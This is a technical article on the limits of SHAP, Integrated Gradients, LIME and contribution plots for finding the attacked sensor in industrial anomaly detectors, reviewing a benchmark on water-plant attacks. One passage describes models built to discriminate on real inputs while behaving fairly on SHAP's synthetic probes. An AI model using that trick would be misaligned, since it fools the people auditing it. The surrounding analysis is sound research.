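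Normal records again score 2 on average, and the alarm readings, X = 2 and Y = 3, score 4 + 1 = 5. When marginal SHAP keeps only X, it holds X at 2 and draws Y from all normal records. It may draw Y = −1, which is ordinary by itself but, with X = 2, implies a side stream of −3. That is three standard deviations below average, so the score is 4 + 9 = 13. The average score is 10 with only X kept and 11 with only Y kept, both at least twice the real alarm's score. Marginal SHAP gives X 1 and Y 2, and these values depend heavily on scores for readings that the pipe almost never produces.

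Rozenfeld replies that such problems come from sparse data or from models that extrapolate badly, and that analysts can often fix them at least partly. That may be true of a model that predicts loan defaults, but better extrapolation wouldn't help with an anomaly detector, because it is supposed to give impossible readings a high score.

The weakness also allows deliberate deception. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on KernelSHAP by Slack and colleagues. They built models that discriminate illegally on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations look fair.

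Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22". The marginal version depends on the model's outputs for inputs unlike any in its training data. The conditional version needs a separate distribution for every subset of inputs, which is far too many for a whole plant. Analysts have to approximate these distributions with a second model of how the sensors relate, and errors in that model can change the ranking even if the detector stays the same.

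### Conditioning does not recover the cause

Conditional SHAP is no better suited to finding a root cause, even though it takes account of how the sensors move together. An example is the two meters with the original detector, whose score is x² + y²/2.

If X is 2, Y is 2 plus the side stream, so Y averages 2 with a variance of 1. The average of y² is then 4 + 1 = 5, and the average score is 4 + 2.5 = 6.5. If Y is 3, X accounts for half of the deviation on average in normal records, because X and the side stream vary equally. X then averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.5, so the average of x² is 2.75 and the average score is 2.75 + 4.5 = 7.25.

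| Sensors that keep their readings | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 2 | 2 |
| X only | 5 | 6.5 |
| Y only | 5.5 | 7.25 |
| X and Y | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Adding X raises the conditional average by 4.5 when X comes first and by 1.25 when it comes second, so X gets the mean, 2.875. Adding Y raises it by 5.25 when Y comes first and by 2 when it comes second, so Y gets 3.625. Y still ranks first, and conditioning has widened its lead over X, the root cause, from 0.5 to 0.75.

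Rozenfeld explains that, for two inputs, the conditional Shapley value is the average of the values from two causal models. If X causes Y, the values are 4.5 for X and 2 for Y. If Y causes X, they are 1.25 and 5.25. Conditional SHAP weights the two models equally because both fit the data equally well. Rozenfeld concludes that it treats correlation as causation and calls it fundamentally flawed. To use only the correct model, an analyst must know which input causes the other, and Shapley methods with a causal graph add this information.

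In the second plant, Y drives X, but the data and alarm readings are the same, so conditional SHAP again gives 2.875 and 3.625. The ranking is correct this time only because Y happens to be the root cause.

One advantage of conditional SHAP is that it can credit a root cause the detector doesn't score. If the detector scored only y²/2, conditional SHAP would give X 0.75 and Y 2.75, whereas marginal SHAP would give X zero. Kumar and colleagues report that some researchers want this indirect credit, for instance to catch a model that discriminates through a stand-in for race, while others find it paradoxical. But conditional SHAP credits X for its correlation with Y whichever one causes the other, so X would also receive 0.75 in the second plant, where it only reacts to Y.

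Kumar and colleagues describe another problem that duplicated sensors can cause. Suppose the log also contains an exact copy of Y that the detector ignores. Conditional SHAP then gives X about 2.33, and Y and its copy about 2.08 each. X now ranks first, although neither the plant nor the score has changed. Marginal SHAP still gives X 3 and Y 3.5, and the copy zero.

However, marginal SHAP values can change when engineers retrain the detector. If two sensors always agree, a model that copies the first and a model that copies the second make identical predictions on normal data, but marginal SHAP gives all the credit to the first sensor in one model and to the second in the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated and equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the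 next, and complete. Conditional SHAP is stable in this example only because it ties the two sensors at 1/4 each, so the operator gets no ranking of the two.

### Choosing a version

Some researchers think both versions are useful. Rozenfeld cites a 2020 proposal by Chen and colleagues to use marginal values to be "true to the model" and conditional values to be "true to the data". This distinction is helpful, but an operator looking for a manipulated valve needs a third kind of explanation that reflects how the plant itself works.

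An analyst may not know which form of SHAP a program computes. Kumar and colleagues listed a conditional and an interventional form of TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases use the marginal form by default. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state which form they chose, since the label "SHAP" doesn't specify it.

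Users' preferences are a poor guide here. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a study in which analysts compared several variants and rated the one that draws every left-out input separately as the clearest. That variant breaks even the correlations among the left-out inputs, so it produces more impossible combinations than ordinary marginal SHAP.

### Credit for a sensor unrelated to the target

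A second criticism is that an input with a large attribution may have nothing to do with the quantity that the model predicts. Suppose we replace the detector with a model that uses the two meters to estimate the side stream N. The model can calculate N exactly as y − x. In normal operation, the flow at X is independent of the side stream, so X alone gives no information about it. The model needs X only to subtract the upstream flow from Y. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

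All three methods give X credit anyway. When X reads 2 and Y reads 3, marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) assign −2 to X and 3 to Y, and LIME gives slopes of −1 and 1. Conditional SHAP assigns −0.25 to X and 1.25 to Y. If the real flow at X falls by 1, Y falls by 1 too, and the estimate doesn't change. But an engineer might wrongly conclude from the attributions that a high flow at X means a small side stream, or that reducing the flow at X would raise the estimate.

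Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, prove for a simple classification problem that marginal SHAP, conditional SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME all give non-zero importance to an input that, on its own, contains no information about the class. The first input is the class label, −1 or 1, plus noise. The second is only noise, correlated with the noise in the first. The best linear model subtracts part of the second input from the first. With a noise correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, its coefficients are about 0.70 and −0.71, so the uninformative input has slightly more weight than the informative one.

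*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example of how the result can mislead. Diabetes and a carbohydrate-rich breakfast both raise a patient's blood glucose. Shapley values based on conditional averages make the breakfast appear to lower the probability of diabetes, because the breakfast explains a high glucose reading and so makes diabetes a less likely explanation. Only someone who knows the causal graph can tell that the breakfast doesn't protect against diabetes.

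One reply is that the model does use the suppressor and would predict worse without it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, accept that most attribution methods aim to find the inputs a model uses, but object that people want the results for other purposes, such as choosing where to intervene. For these purposes, they require an important input to be statistically associated with the target. They consider this association necessary but not sufficient. In the two-sensor example, both meters are associated with the anomaly score, but only one is the root cause.

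Martin and Haufe object to the requirement because an input can matter only in combination with others. If two switches are each set to −1 or 1 at random and the target is their product, neither switch alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it completely. The proof by Wilming and colleagues covers only a linear problem with two inputs, and they leave more complex models to future work. They found several methods that give the suppressor a score of zero, including one based on the covariance between each input and the model's output.

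Plant detectors probably contain many subtractions like this, because they learn to remove normal variation. The term (y − x)² in the improved detector is one example.

### Explaining the prediction instead of the error

Fung and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to explain a plant detector's prediction, not its error. Idé and Abe (2023) show in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* that explaining the prediction doesn't explain the anomaly. They study models that predict one quantity from others, with an alarm when the observed value is far from the prediction. In this setting, they call LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients "deviation-agnostic", meaning that the explanations don't take into account the gap between the observed value and the prediction.

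Suppose a detector predicts a flow of 2.5 from the past minute of readings. The attributions divide up the 2.5, and they are the same whether the meter then shows 2.5 or 0. Explaining the prediction minus the observed value doesn't change them, because subtracting a fixed number leaves the slopes and differences that the attributions are computed from unchanged.

The squared error, which Fung and colleagues used for the gradient methods, partly avoids this problem. Its slope for each input is the slope of the prediction multiplied by twice the error, so the error does affect the result. But if the score contains only one sensor's error, this factor is the same for every input, so it scales all the slopes equally and doesn't change their order of size. The order can change only when the score combines the errors of several sensors.

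### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Attributions can also mislead about the detector itself. For example, two possible scores for a single reading x are x² and 6x − 2x². Both are 0 at a baseline of 0 and 4 at a reading of 2, so any method with the completeness property must attribute 4 to the reading in both cases. But if the reading rises slightly above 2, the first score goes up and the second goes down.

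Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalise this observation in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result applies to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate terms, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own term. Suppose a user tries to tell from the attribution which of two behaviours the model has near the actual readings, such as whether the output rises or falls with an input. In the worst case, the user's success rates for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin flip.

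The proof assumes that the input varies continuously around its actual value and that some of the baseline data lie outside the region in question. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks are. One can then give the attribution any desired value by changing the model's behaviour further from the readings while keeping it fixed near them. The proof doesn't apply to linear models, whose attributions do reveal their behaviour.

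Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, to check whether attributions fail on models that come from real training as well as on contrived ones. They tested whether attributions could show which direction of change in a feature raises the output, and whether the output responds to small changes at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

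They propose querying the model directly. For ten inputs and a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, without false alarms. An operator can likewise check whether the alarm would stop if one sensor returned to normal by entering a normal reading for that sensor and looking at the score. But no number of queries can identify the root cause in the two-sensor example, because both plants have the same detector.

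The theorem concerns small changes near the actual readings, so it doesn't imply that SHAP ranks manipulated sensors at random. Tests on recorded attacks can measure how often SHAP ranks them near the top.

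## How blame moves to the wrong sensor

When a ranking puts the wrong sensor first, an engineer can usually trace the error to the plant, where one disturbance changes many readings, or to how the detector and the attribution method handle those readings.

### Valves that move together

In stage 3 of SWaT, the backwash cycle that cleans the membranes changes several valves, a pump and a flow reading together. A detector trained on normal data learns to predict each of these variables from the others. If an attacker opens one valve outside the cycle, the readings match neither filtering nor backwashing, and the prediction error can appear at any variable in the group.

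*ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) describes an attack on MV303, a valve in this stage. SHAP spread the blame over many components. The paper's method, also called ShaTS, treats each component's whole time window as one player in the Shapley calculation. It put most of the blame on MV301, a different valve in the same stage. It did identify the correct stage, giving it 70.8% of the importance, compared with 39.4% under SHAP. Unlike the detectors described so far, the model was a classifier whose training data included labelled attacks.

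If the log omits the driver, these methods can only attribute the anomaly to other variables. In another SWaT attack, the attackers manipulated MV504, a reverse-osmosis valve that is not among the 51 logged variables. SHAP pointed to sensors in stage 1, at the other end of the plant. Malarkkan, Bai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking Spatio-Temporal Anomaly Detection* that detectors relying on correlation alone are open to confounding (the effect of a common driver) and raise more false alarms as a result.

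### Effects further down the line

During an attack on the inlet valve MV101 in the ShaTS test, SHAP ranked first FIT101, the downstream meter that measures the water coming through that valve. A technician sent to the meter would probably find it working.

The order in which readings go wrong can help identify the cause. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) traces an attack on two chemical analysers, AIT402 and AIT502, through the weights a detector gives to links between variables at each moment. The analysers become inconsistent immediately. A level sensor, LIT401, reacts next, and the flow meter FIT503 stands out only later. The attacked analysers stay prominent throughout, so blame doesn't always move to another sensor. But in the attack on AIT504, the alarm came only after many other variables had drifted.

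*Reconstruction-Based Diagnosis through Gödel-Regularized Virtual Observability* (2026) reports that its method isolates a fault usefully when a lasting symptom appears close to the fault before competing symptoms appear elsewhere. It also reports that a model with a lower reconstruction error doesn't necessarily diagnose faults better.

### Controllers that answer a false reading

Feedback can carry a disturbance upstream. If an attacker lowers the reading from level sensor LIT101, the controller opens valve MV101 to refill a tank that is already full. The open valve, the inflow and the eventual overflow are all real and unusual for a full tank. But the valve is operating according to its control rule, so an operator who inspects it will find nothing wrong.

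For an attack on the sensor LIT101, the causal model in *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) assigns an effect strength of 0.89 to that sensor and lower values to two components downstream of it, MV101 (0.34) and the pump P101 (0.28). Evangelatos and colleagues likewise treat the variables that register a tank overflow as effects. The attributions alone don't show the direction of cause and effect, and their graph has no arrows, so they take the direction from the control logic and the order of events.

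Feedback also distorts what a detector learns from normal data. The controller opens the inlet valve when the tank is low, so an open valve often coincides with a low level in the data, even though opening the valve raises the level. A model that learns only which values occur together may get this effect backwards. In *LaplaceDiag*, Niggemann (2026) warns that feedback can bias estimates of how actuators affect sensors, and that checking whether the actuators vary enough to separate their effects does not rule out this bias.

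A controller can hide a disturbance in the variable it controls. If the raw-water tank leaks, the controller opens the inlet valve more often to keep the level in its usual range, so the anomaly appears in the valve readings instead of the level readings.

### A baseline from another operating mode

The choice of baseline can move all the blame from one component to another. Suppose a detector has learned that an open inlet valve (1) gives a flow of 2.5 and a closed one (0) gives no flow. Its score is

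score = (flow reading − 2.5 × valve position)²

An attacker falsifies the flow meter, which shows 0 while the valve is open, so the score is 6.25. Integrated Gradients gives these results with three baselines, each of which scores 0:

| Baseline | Valve | Flow meter |
|---|---|---|
| valve open, flow 2.5 | 0 | 6.25 |
| valve closed, flow 0 | 6.25 | 0 |
| average of normal data (valve 0.7, flow 1.75) | 1.875 | 4.375 |

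The closed-valve baseline is a normal state of the plant, but the meter's false reading of 0 matches it, so the valve gets all the blame and the meter gets none.

For each sensor, Mishra and colleagues find the three normal windows in which the other sensors' readings are most similar to those during the alarm, and substitute that sensor's readings from those windows. They prove that the result can differ from a comparison with all normal data by at most a constant times the distance between the sensor's overall distribution of readings and its distribution in the present context. Choosing windows this way can therefore matter most for sensors whose normal readings depend heavily on the operating mode.

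With only a valve and a flow meter, replacing each reading with the value that would be normal given the other produces a tie. Given an open valve, a normal flow is 2.5, and substituting that value lowers the anomaly score to 0. Given a flow of 0, a normal valve is closed, and substituting that also lowers the score to 0. A third reading is needed to break the tie. If the water level kept rising, changing the valve reading to closed would leave the rise unexplained, so the meter would rank first.

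### On/off actuators treated as continuous numbers

Franco de la Peña and colleagues count 44 SWaT components whose values vary, of which 19 switch between a few fixed states. Most detectors treat these states as ordinary numbers. Fung and colleagues suspect that this is why attribution methods did worst on actuators with such states in their tests.

The slope at a fixed state may be meaningless. A network trained only on valve positions 0 and 1 can switch its prediction sharply anywhere between them. If it switches near 0.5, the slope at 1 is zero, and a saliency map gives the valve a score of zero even when the valve's position alone causes the anomaly. Integrated Gradients captures the switch, but it does so by adding up slopes at half-open positions, for which the network had no training data.

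Standard deviations are misleading too. A valve that is open half the time has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it is always one standard deviation from its average, and no attack on it can look extreme. A valve that is closed only 1% of the time is about ten standard deviations from its average whenever it closes, even if the controller closed it for a good reason.

Franco de la Peña and colleagues gave each state its own yes-or-no column, which turned the 19 components into 44 columns. If SHAP treated these columns as separate players, it would create records in which a valve is both open and closed. ShaTS avoids this by keeping or replacing all of a component's columns together. It ranked the attacked component first in 14 of the 21 attacks that the model detected, against 6 for SHAP. However, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of grouping states from that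 of grouping time steps.

### One bad reading in a chain of three sensors

An explanation can point to the wrong sensor even when nothing in the plant reacts to the attack. A detector predicts each reading from other readings, so one bad reading distorts the predictions for neighbouring sensors. Process engineers call this smearing.

Three sensors in a row are enough to show it. X1 drives X2, and X2 drives X3:

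- X1 = N₁
- X2 = X1 + N₂
- X3 = X2 + N₃

The noise terms are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The detector predicts each sensor from the other two. With these variances, the best predictions are x₂/2 for X1, (x₁ + x₃)/2 for X2 and x₂ for X3.

Suppose all three sensors read 0, their average, when an attacker falsifies X2's reading to show 4. In a second attack, the attacker changes the real quantity X2 measures to 4, and the change reaches X3.

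| | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False reading at X2** | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| prediction | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| squared error | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| **Physical change at X2** | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| prediction | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| squared error | 4 | 4 | 0 |

After the false reading, X2 and X3 tie for raw error, although X3 is working correctly, because the detector predicted that X3 would follow X2 up to 4 and it didn't. After the physical change, X3 does follow X2 and has no error, but X2 ties with X1, the sensor upstream, because the detector used the high value at X2 to predict a higher value at X1. Ranking sensors by raw error can't identify the attacked sensor in either case.

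### What attribution can repair

Applied to the total error, attribution breaks both ties. The score is

score = (x₁ − x₂/2)² + (x₂ − (x₁ + x₃)/2)² + (x₃ − x₂)²

For a score of this form and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients multiplies each reading by half the score's slope at that reading. After the false reading, the slope for X2 is 18, so X2 gets 4 × 9 = 36 and the other two get 0. X2 appears in all three terms of the score, so its attribution includes the errors it caused at its neighbours as well as its own. After the physical change, the attributions for X1, X2 and X3 are 0, 12 and −4. X3's is negative because its high reading agrees with X2's, which lowers the score.

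Marginal SHAP gives almost the same results: −0.5, 35.5 and −1 for the false reading, and −0.5, 11.5 and −5 for the physical change. LIME's slopes for the physical change are −6, 6 and −2, so ranking them by absolute value ties X1 and X2 again.

The repair isn't guaranteed even with Integrated Gradients. X1 got exactly 0 in both cases because its reading equalled the baseline. Suppose instead that X1 happens to be at −2, which is low but not extraordinary, when an attacker forces the quantity at X2 to 2 and X3 follows. The attributions for X1, X2 and X3 are then 8, 7 and −2, so X1 ranks first.

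In the two-sensor example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients put the downstream meter, Y, first. The detector scores each reading separately, with no term connecting the two meters, so neither method can move blame from Y back to the root cause, X. Fung and colleagues see a similar weakness in two statistical detectors that model each variable on its own. They think these detectors are especially likely to flag components that merely responded to an attack.

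Learning the relation between the two meters would not have put X, the meter the attacker changed, first in the ranking. If the detector predicted each meter from the other, readings of 2 and 3 would give squared errors of 0.25 and 1. Their total of 1.25 is below the normal average of 1.5, so there would be no reason for an alarm. Integrated Gradients would give −1 to X and 2.25 to Y. X has no measured cause in this example, and Y followed X as it should, so the attack broke no relation that the detector had learned. In the chain, by contrast, X2 stopped fitting X1. Which sensor ranks first therefore depends on the attribution method, the relations the detector has learned, and whether the attack breaks them.

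### Contribution plots and what was proved about them

Process engineers encountered smearing long before SHAP existed. Many of them monitor plants with principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses many correlated readings into a few underlying patterns. The anomaly score is the sum of the squared differences between the readings and their reconstruction from these patterns. A contribution plot shows each variable's squared difference as a bar, so it is raw-error ranking for a PCA detector.

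Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000), in *Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring*, demonstrated the problem using three highly correlated measurements from an industrial heating system, two temperatures and a pressure. They built a model from 45 normal batches and then simulated a batch in which one temperature and the pressure jumped halfway through. The other temperature stayed exactly on target but still showed large errors. Errors even appeared before the jump, because the model compressed the whole batch at once. Calculating the errors as the data came in removed the smearing over time but not between variables.

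They also proposed comparing each contribution with its usual size in normal operation. In the three-sensor chain, the normal squared errors average 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Dividing the contributions by these averages gives 8, 32 and 16 for the false reading, which correctly ranks X2 first. For the physical change, it gives 8, 8 and 0, so X1 and X2 remain tied.

*Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (Alcala and Qin, 2008) showed that classic contribution plots can point to the wrong sensor however large the fault is. The paper considers the simplest case, in which one sensor is wrong and all others are exactly at their average. Suppose three sensors are so correlated that the detector checks only one combination of them, with weights of 6/7, 3/7 and 2/7. If the third sensor is wrong, the first sensor's bar in the plot is nine times as tall as the third's, for an error of any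 size.

Their alternative, the reconstruction-based contribution, measures how far the score would fall if an analyst replaced one reading with whatever value made the score lowest. For a score written as xᵀMx, where the matrix M holds the coefficients of all squares and products, it is

RBCᵢ = [(Mx)ᵢ]² / Mᵢᵢ

Alcala and Qin proved that, in the simple case above, no other sensor can have a larger reconstruction-based contribution than the faulty one. The proof uses the fact that the score is never negative, which implies MᵢᵢMⱼⱼ ≥ Mᵢⱼ² for any two sensors. But the theorem allows ties. In the example with weights of 6/7, 3/7 and 2/7, all three sensors get the same value, because correcting any one of them would bring the score to zero.

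They also simulated 2,000 modest single-sensor faults in a six-variable process. With faults of this size, ordinary variation can change the ranking. Among the faults that the squared error detected, the contribution plot ranked the faulty sensor first in 78.3%, and the new method did so in 90.9%.

The theorem does not cover a fault that spreads through the process. In the chain, the reconstruction-based contributions of X1, X2 and X3 for the false reading are 12.8, 36 and 28.8, so X2 rightly ranks first. For the physical change they are 7.2, 4 and 0.8, so X1 ranks first instead. Raising X1 to 2.4 would make the readings look normal again, while no change to X2 alone would bring them as close to normal, because X3 has already changed in response to X2.

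Alcala and Qin note that the method can also test a whole pattern of changes. The pattern "X2 and X3 rise together" has a contribution of 8, the entire score, which is more than the 7.2 for X1. But only someone who knows that X2 drives X3 would read this pattern as a sign of a disturbance at X2.

### Later results on smearing

*Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, 2013) traces smearing to the compression step, which mixes good and bad readings before the model expands them again. The paper finds smearing in all three general methods it analyses. Smearing increases between variables that are correlated in the training data and depends on how many patterns the analyst keeps. The paper attributes it to PCA modelling correlation and not causation.

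Partial decomposition, one of their three methods, multiplies each reading by the corresponding entry of Mx. For a PCA score, this is the same calculation as Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, though it predates that method. If one reading is false and all other sensors are at their average, both methods give those other sensors zero, so neither can blame the wrong sensor.

The guarantees no longer hold when two sensors are wrong at once. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues simulated such faults and found that classic contributions to the squared error isolated the right sensors in at most 7% of cases. Ranking the sensors by their distance from average did better overall than any of the three methods. They therefore recommend using all variables together to detect a fault, but looking at each variable separately to locate it, unless the PCA patterns have a clear physical meaning.

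That advice suits the simulated faults, which were errors added to sensor readings while the rest of the process ran normally. It is less suited to disturbances that spread through the process. In the two-sensor example, the downstream meter is slightly further from its average than X is, measured in standard deviations, so the recommended ranking puts the meter first.

The same limit applies to *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019), which tested conditional Shapley values on a table of car specifications. Each of 957 trials replaced one value in a record with the highest value of that feature in the test data. The altered feature had the largest Shapley value in 48.4% of trials and the largest raw reconstruction error in 31.6%. When the altered feature was a car's weight, the largest raw error could appear at engine size. Shapley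 values reduced this smearing, but the car's other features could not react to the change.

Newer methods rely on similar assumptions. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) uses ARCANA, which looks for a small correction to a few readings that lets a neural network reconstruct the data well. Like the reconstruction-based contribution, it identifies which readings would have to be different for the alarm to clear. It assumes that a fault affects only a few variables, but that assumption often fails once the rest of a plant has reacted.

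Niggemann tested a way to use knowledge of the actuators instead. In each of 120 simulated recordings, one of two pumps lost 40% or 60% of its effectiveness, and the log held only the pump commands and three tank levels. An approach based on Alcala and Qin's work compared the errors in the levels with each pump's usual effect. It singled out the faulty pump in 70 recordings and left several candidates in 49. Niggemann's method re-estimated each pump's effect from the current data, compared it with the healthy effect, and singled out the faulty pump in 113 recordings. The simulated plant had no feedback, and independently varied commands made it possible to distinguish the two pumps' effects.

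## A test on 156 manipulations

In February 2024, Fung and colleagues published a comparison of attribution methods on attacks where the correct attribution is known. Earlier studies had reported encouraging results, but on few attacks. According to Fung and colleagues, Kravchik and Shabtai had located eight of ten SWaT attacks by looking at the one to four components with the largest raw errors. Hwang and Lee had tested two attacks on another dataset. Fung and colleagues assembled 156 manipulations, of which 43 came from SWaT, 24 from WADI and 89 from the Tennessee Eastman simulator. They trained five detectors and adapted eight attribution methods, but took only three of the methods beyond a preliminary benchmark.

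### The manipulations and the detectors

The attacker changed a sensor reading in 96 of the manipulations and an actuator in 60. Fung and colleagues measured the size of each manipulation as the number of standard deviations between the variable's normal average and the highest value the attacker gave it. In the water plants, sizes ranged from 0.06, well within normal variation, to 91. In the simulator, the researchers set the sizes themselves at two, three or five standard deviations.

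Three of the detectors are neural networks that predict every variable from the last 50 readings of all variables. The convolutional network (CNN) detects short patterns in time, while the GRU and the LSTM pass information from one reading to the next. All three are small, with two layers of 64 units. The other two are statistical and treat each variable separately. The auto-regressive model (AR) predicts a variable from its last ten values. PASAD compresses a long stretch of one variable's readings into a few patterns and measures how far the result is from normal.

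A manipulation counted as detected if the anomaly score crossed the threshold at any point during the attack. This rule favors AR and PASAD, which were given a lower threshold than the networks because they detected very little at the stricter one. About one normal score in 200 exceeded the lower threshold. At one reading a second, a ten-minute attack that had no effect would produce about three alarms on average, compared with 0.3 for the networks. Some of the statistical detectors' detections may therefore be false alarms that occurred during an attack, and a ranking computed from a false alarm can be correct only by chance.

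### Why LIME and Integrated Gradients dropped out

To choose among the attribution methods, Fung and colleagues built a benchmark in which one variable causes all the error. They ran a detector on a window of normal readings and stored its prediction as if it were the plant's true next state, so the error was zero. Then they shifted one variable in the window by two standard deviations, ran the detector again and compared the new prediction with the stored one. A correct method would rank the shifted variable first. They repeated this for every variable, with the three networks and three plants.

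Ranking variables by raw error worked badly here, probably because of smearing. For the CNN trained on SWaT, the shifted variable had an average rank of 16.4 by raw error, 2.6 by both saliency maps and SHAP, and 3.8 by LEMNA. Saliency maps and LEMNA beat raw error for every network and plant, and SHAP did so except in the Tennessee Eastman process. The study then tested these three methods on the attacks.

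LIME generally did worse than SHAP and LEMNA. Fung and colleagues attribute this to LIME's linear approximation, which may miss how the variables interact. That can't be the whole explanation, because KernelSHAP also fits a linear function. LIME also differs in that it reports slopes, which don't reflect how far a variable has moved, and the correct answer in this benchmark is the variable that moved.

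Integrated Gradients did worse than the plain saliency map for every network and plant, although it usually does better on images. Fung and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing a baseline. A detector with one variable shows how the baseline can cause errors. Suppose the detector predicts that a reading will not change. The reading is 2, its average is 0, and the benchmark shifts it to 4 while the stored next state remains 2. The score is (4 − 2)² = 4. At the baseline of 0, the score is (0 − 2)², which is also 4. Integrated Gradients divides the difference between the two scores among the variables, so it gives the shifted variable 0. The saliency map multiplies the reading by the slope of the score, so it gives the variable 4 × 4 = 16.

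The study therefore has no results for LIME or Integrated Gradients on the recorded attacks. Both were eliminated based on tests on artificial inputs, in which no other part of the plant could react to the change.

### Rankings at the moment of the alarm

Fung and colleagues first ranked the variables by raw error at the first alarm in each attack:

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Ranked first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 | AvgRank |
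|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

These figures are far better than chance but much worse than eight out of ten. Even with the best detector, the manipulated variable was not among the ten largest errors in 28% of cases. Each detector is also scored only on the attacks it detected, so the rows cover different sets of attacks. The GRU has the lowest AvgRank, but it missed 70 of the 156 manipulations, including more than half of those in SWaT. The ones it missed may have been harder.

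AR and PASAD did worst. Fung and colleagues say this is because both flagged components that only reacted to the attack. The lower threshold and the false alarms it allows could also explain part of the gap.

Ranking variables by raw error, the simplest method, worked best with all three networks, which reverses the result of the benchmark. Its AvgRank was 0.141 to 0.187, compared with 0.193 to 0.224 for SHAP, 0.221 to 0.257 for saliency maps and 0.236 to 0.246 for LEMNA. In a plant with 51 variables, SHAP would rank the manipulated variable about tenth or eleventh on average. In their conference talk, Fung and colleagues concluded that off-the-shelf attribution methods "are not yet successful" for such anomalies.

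### Alarms that come too early or too late

An attribution method explains the window of 50 readings before the alarm, and what that window contains depends on when the alarm comes. In the attack on the conductivity sensor AIT504 (SWaT attack 10), the GRU's alarm came more than 100 seconds late, so the window began at least 50 seconds into the attack, when many variables had already drifted. A window that ended at the start of the attack would avoid the drift, but it would contain only normal readings.

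Fung and colleagues therefore tried a window that begins exactly when the attack does. It contains 50 readings of the manipulated variable, and the rest of the plant has had less than a minute to react. They call this the "best-guess" timing. The name is misleading, because it takes the start time from the attack records and an operator has no such records. It shows what the methods could do with perfect timing. The ranges below cover the three networks:

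| Method | AvgRank, window before the alarm | AvgRank, window from the attack's start | Same window, attacks that raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.141–0.187 | 0.146–0.177 | 0.334–0.379 |
| Saliency map | 0.221–0.257 | 0.150–0.192 | 0.178–0.186 |
| SHAP | 0.193–0.224 | 0.139–0.171 | 0.172–0.195 |
| LEMNA | 0.236–0.246 | 0.083–0.112 | 0.106–0.136 |

LEMNA gained most. With the aligned window, it would rank the manipulated variable about fourth to sixth in a plant with 51 variables. Fung and colleagues conclude that attribution methods outperform raw error when the window starts with the anomaly, but for detected attacks their figures clearly support this only for LEMNA. SHAP's AvgRank was within 0.007 of raw error's with each network, and slightly worse with the CNN. The saliency map matched raw error once and did worse twice.

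SHAP's advantage is in the attacks that the detector missed. In those attacks, the errors were too small to raise an alarm or to rank the variables well, but SHAP did almost as well as on the detected attacks. This is of little use in real time, because there is no alarm to prompt anyone to look for an explanation. It could help an engineer who already suspects an attack and is looking through stored readings, which is one reason Fung and colleagues recommend attribution for later investigation as well as for live alarms. The engineer would still have to decide which window to trust.

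They also grouped the detected manipulations by the delay between the start of the attack and the alarm. The ranges again cover the three networks, with the rankings computed at the alarm:

| Delay in readings | Manipulations per network | Raw error | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 50 | 38–56 | 0.200–0.253 | 0.207–0.279 | 0.359–0.402 |
| 50 to 99 | 9–12 | 0.101–0.228 | 0.071–0.113 | 0.093–0.124 |
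| 100 or more | 36–48 | 0.087–0.149 | 0.182–0.220 | 0.096–0.124 |

Plant operators want early alarms, but these gave the worst rankings in nearly every case. If the alarm comes ten seconds into an attack, 40 of the 50 readings in the window are normal. This explains most of LEMNA's poor results at the moment of the alarm. Without the early alarms, its AvgRank fell to between 0.101 and 0.116, and it beat raw error with two of the three networks.

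The effect of a late alarm varies more than the attack on AIT504 suggests. SHAP was less accurate when the alarm came after 100 readings than when it came between 50 and 99, as one would expect if it ranked variables that were reacting to the attack above the manipulated one. But LEMNA hardly changed, and raw error was more accurate on late alarms than on early ones with every network. The groups contain different attacks, and the middle one has at most 12, so the differences may come partly from the kind of attack rather than the delay. When Fung and colleagues followed the CNN's rankings through the first 150 seconds of the attacks, raw error started out accurate and got worse, while the saliency map and LEMNA started out inaccurate and improved.

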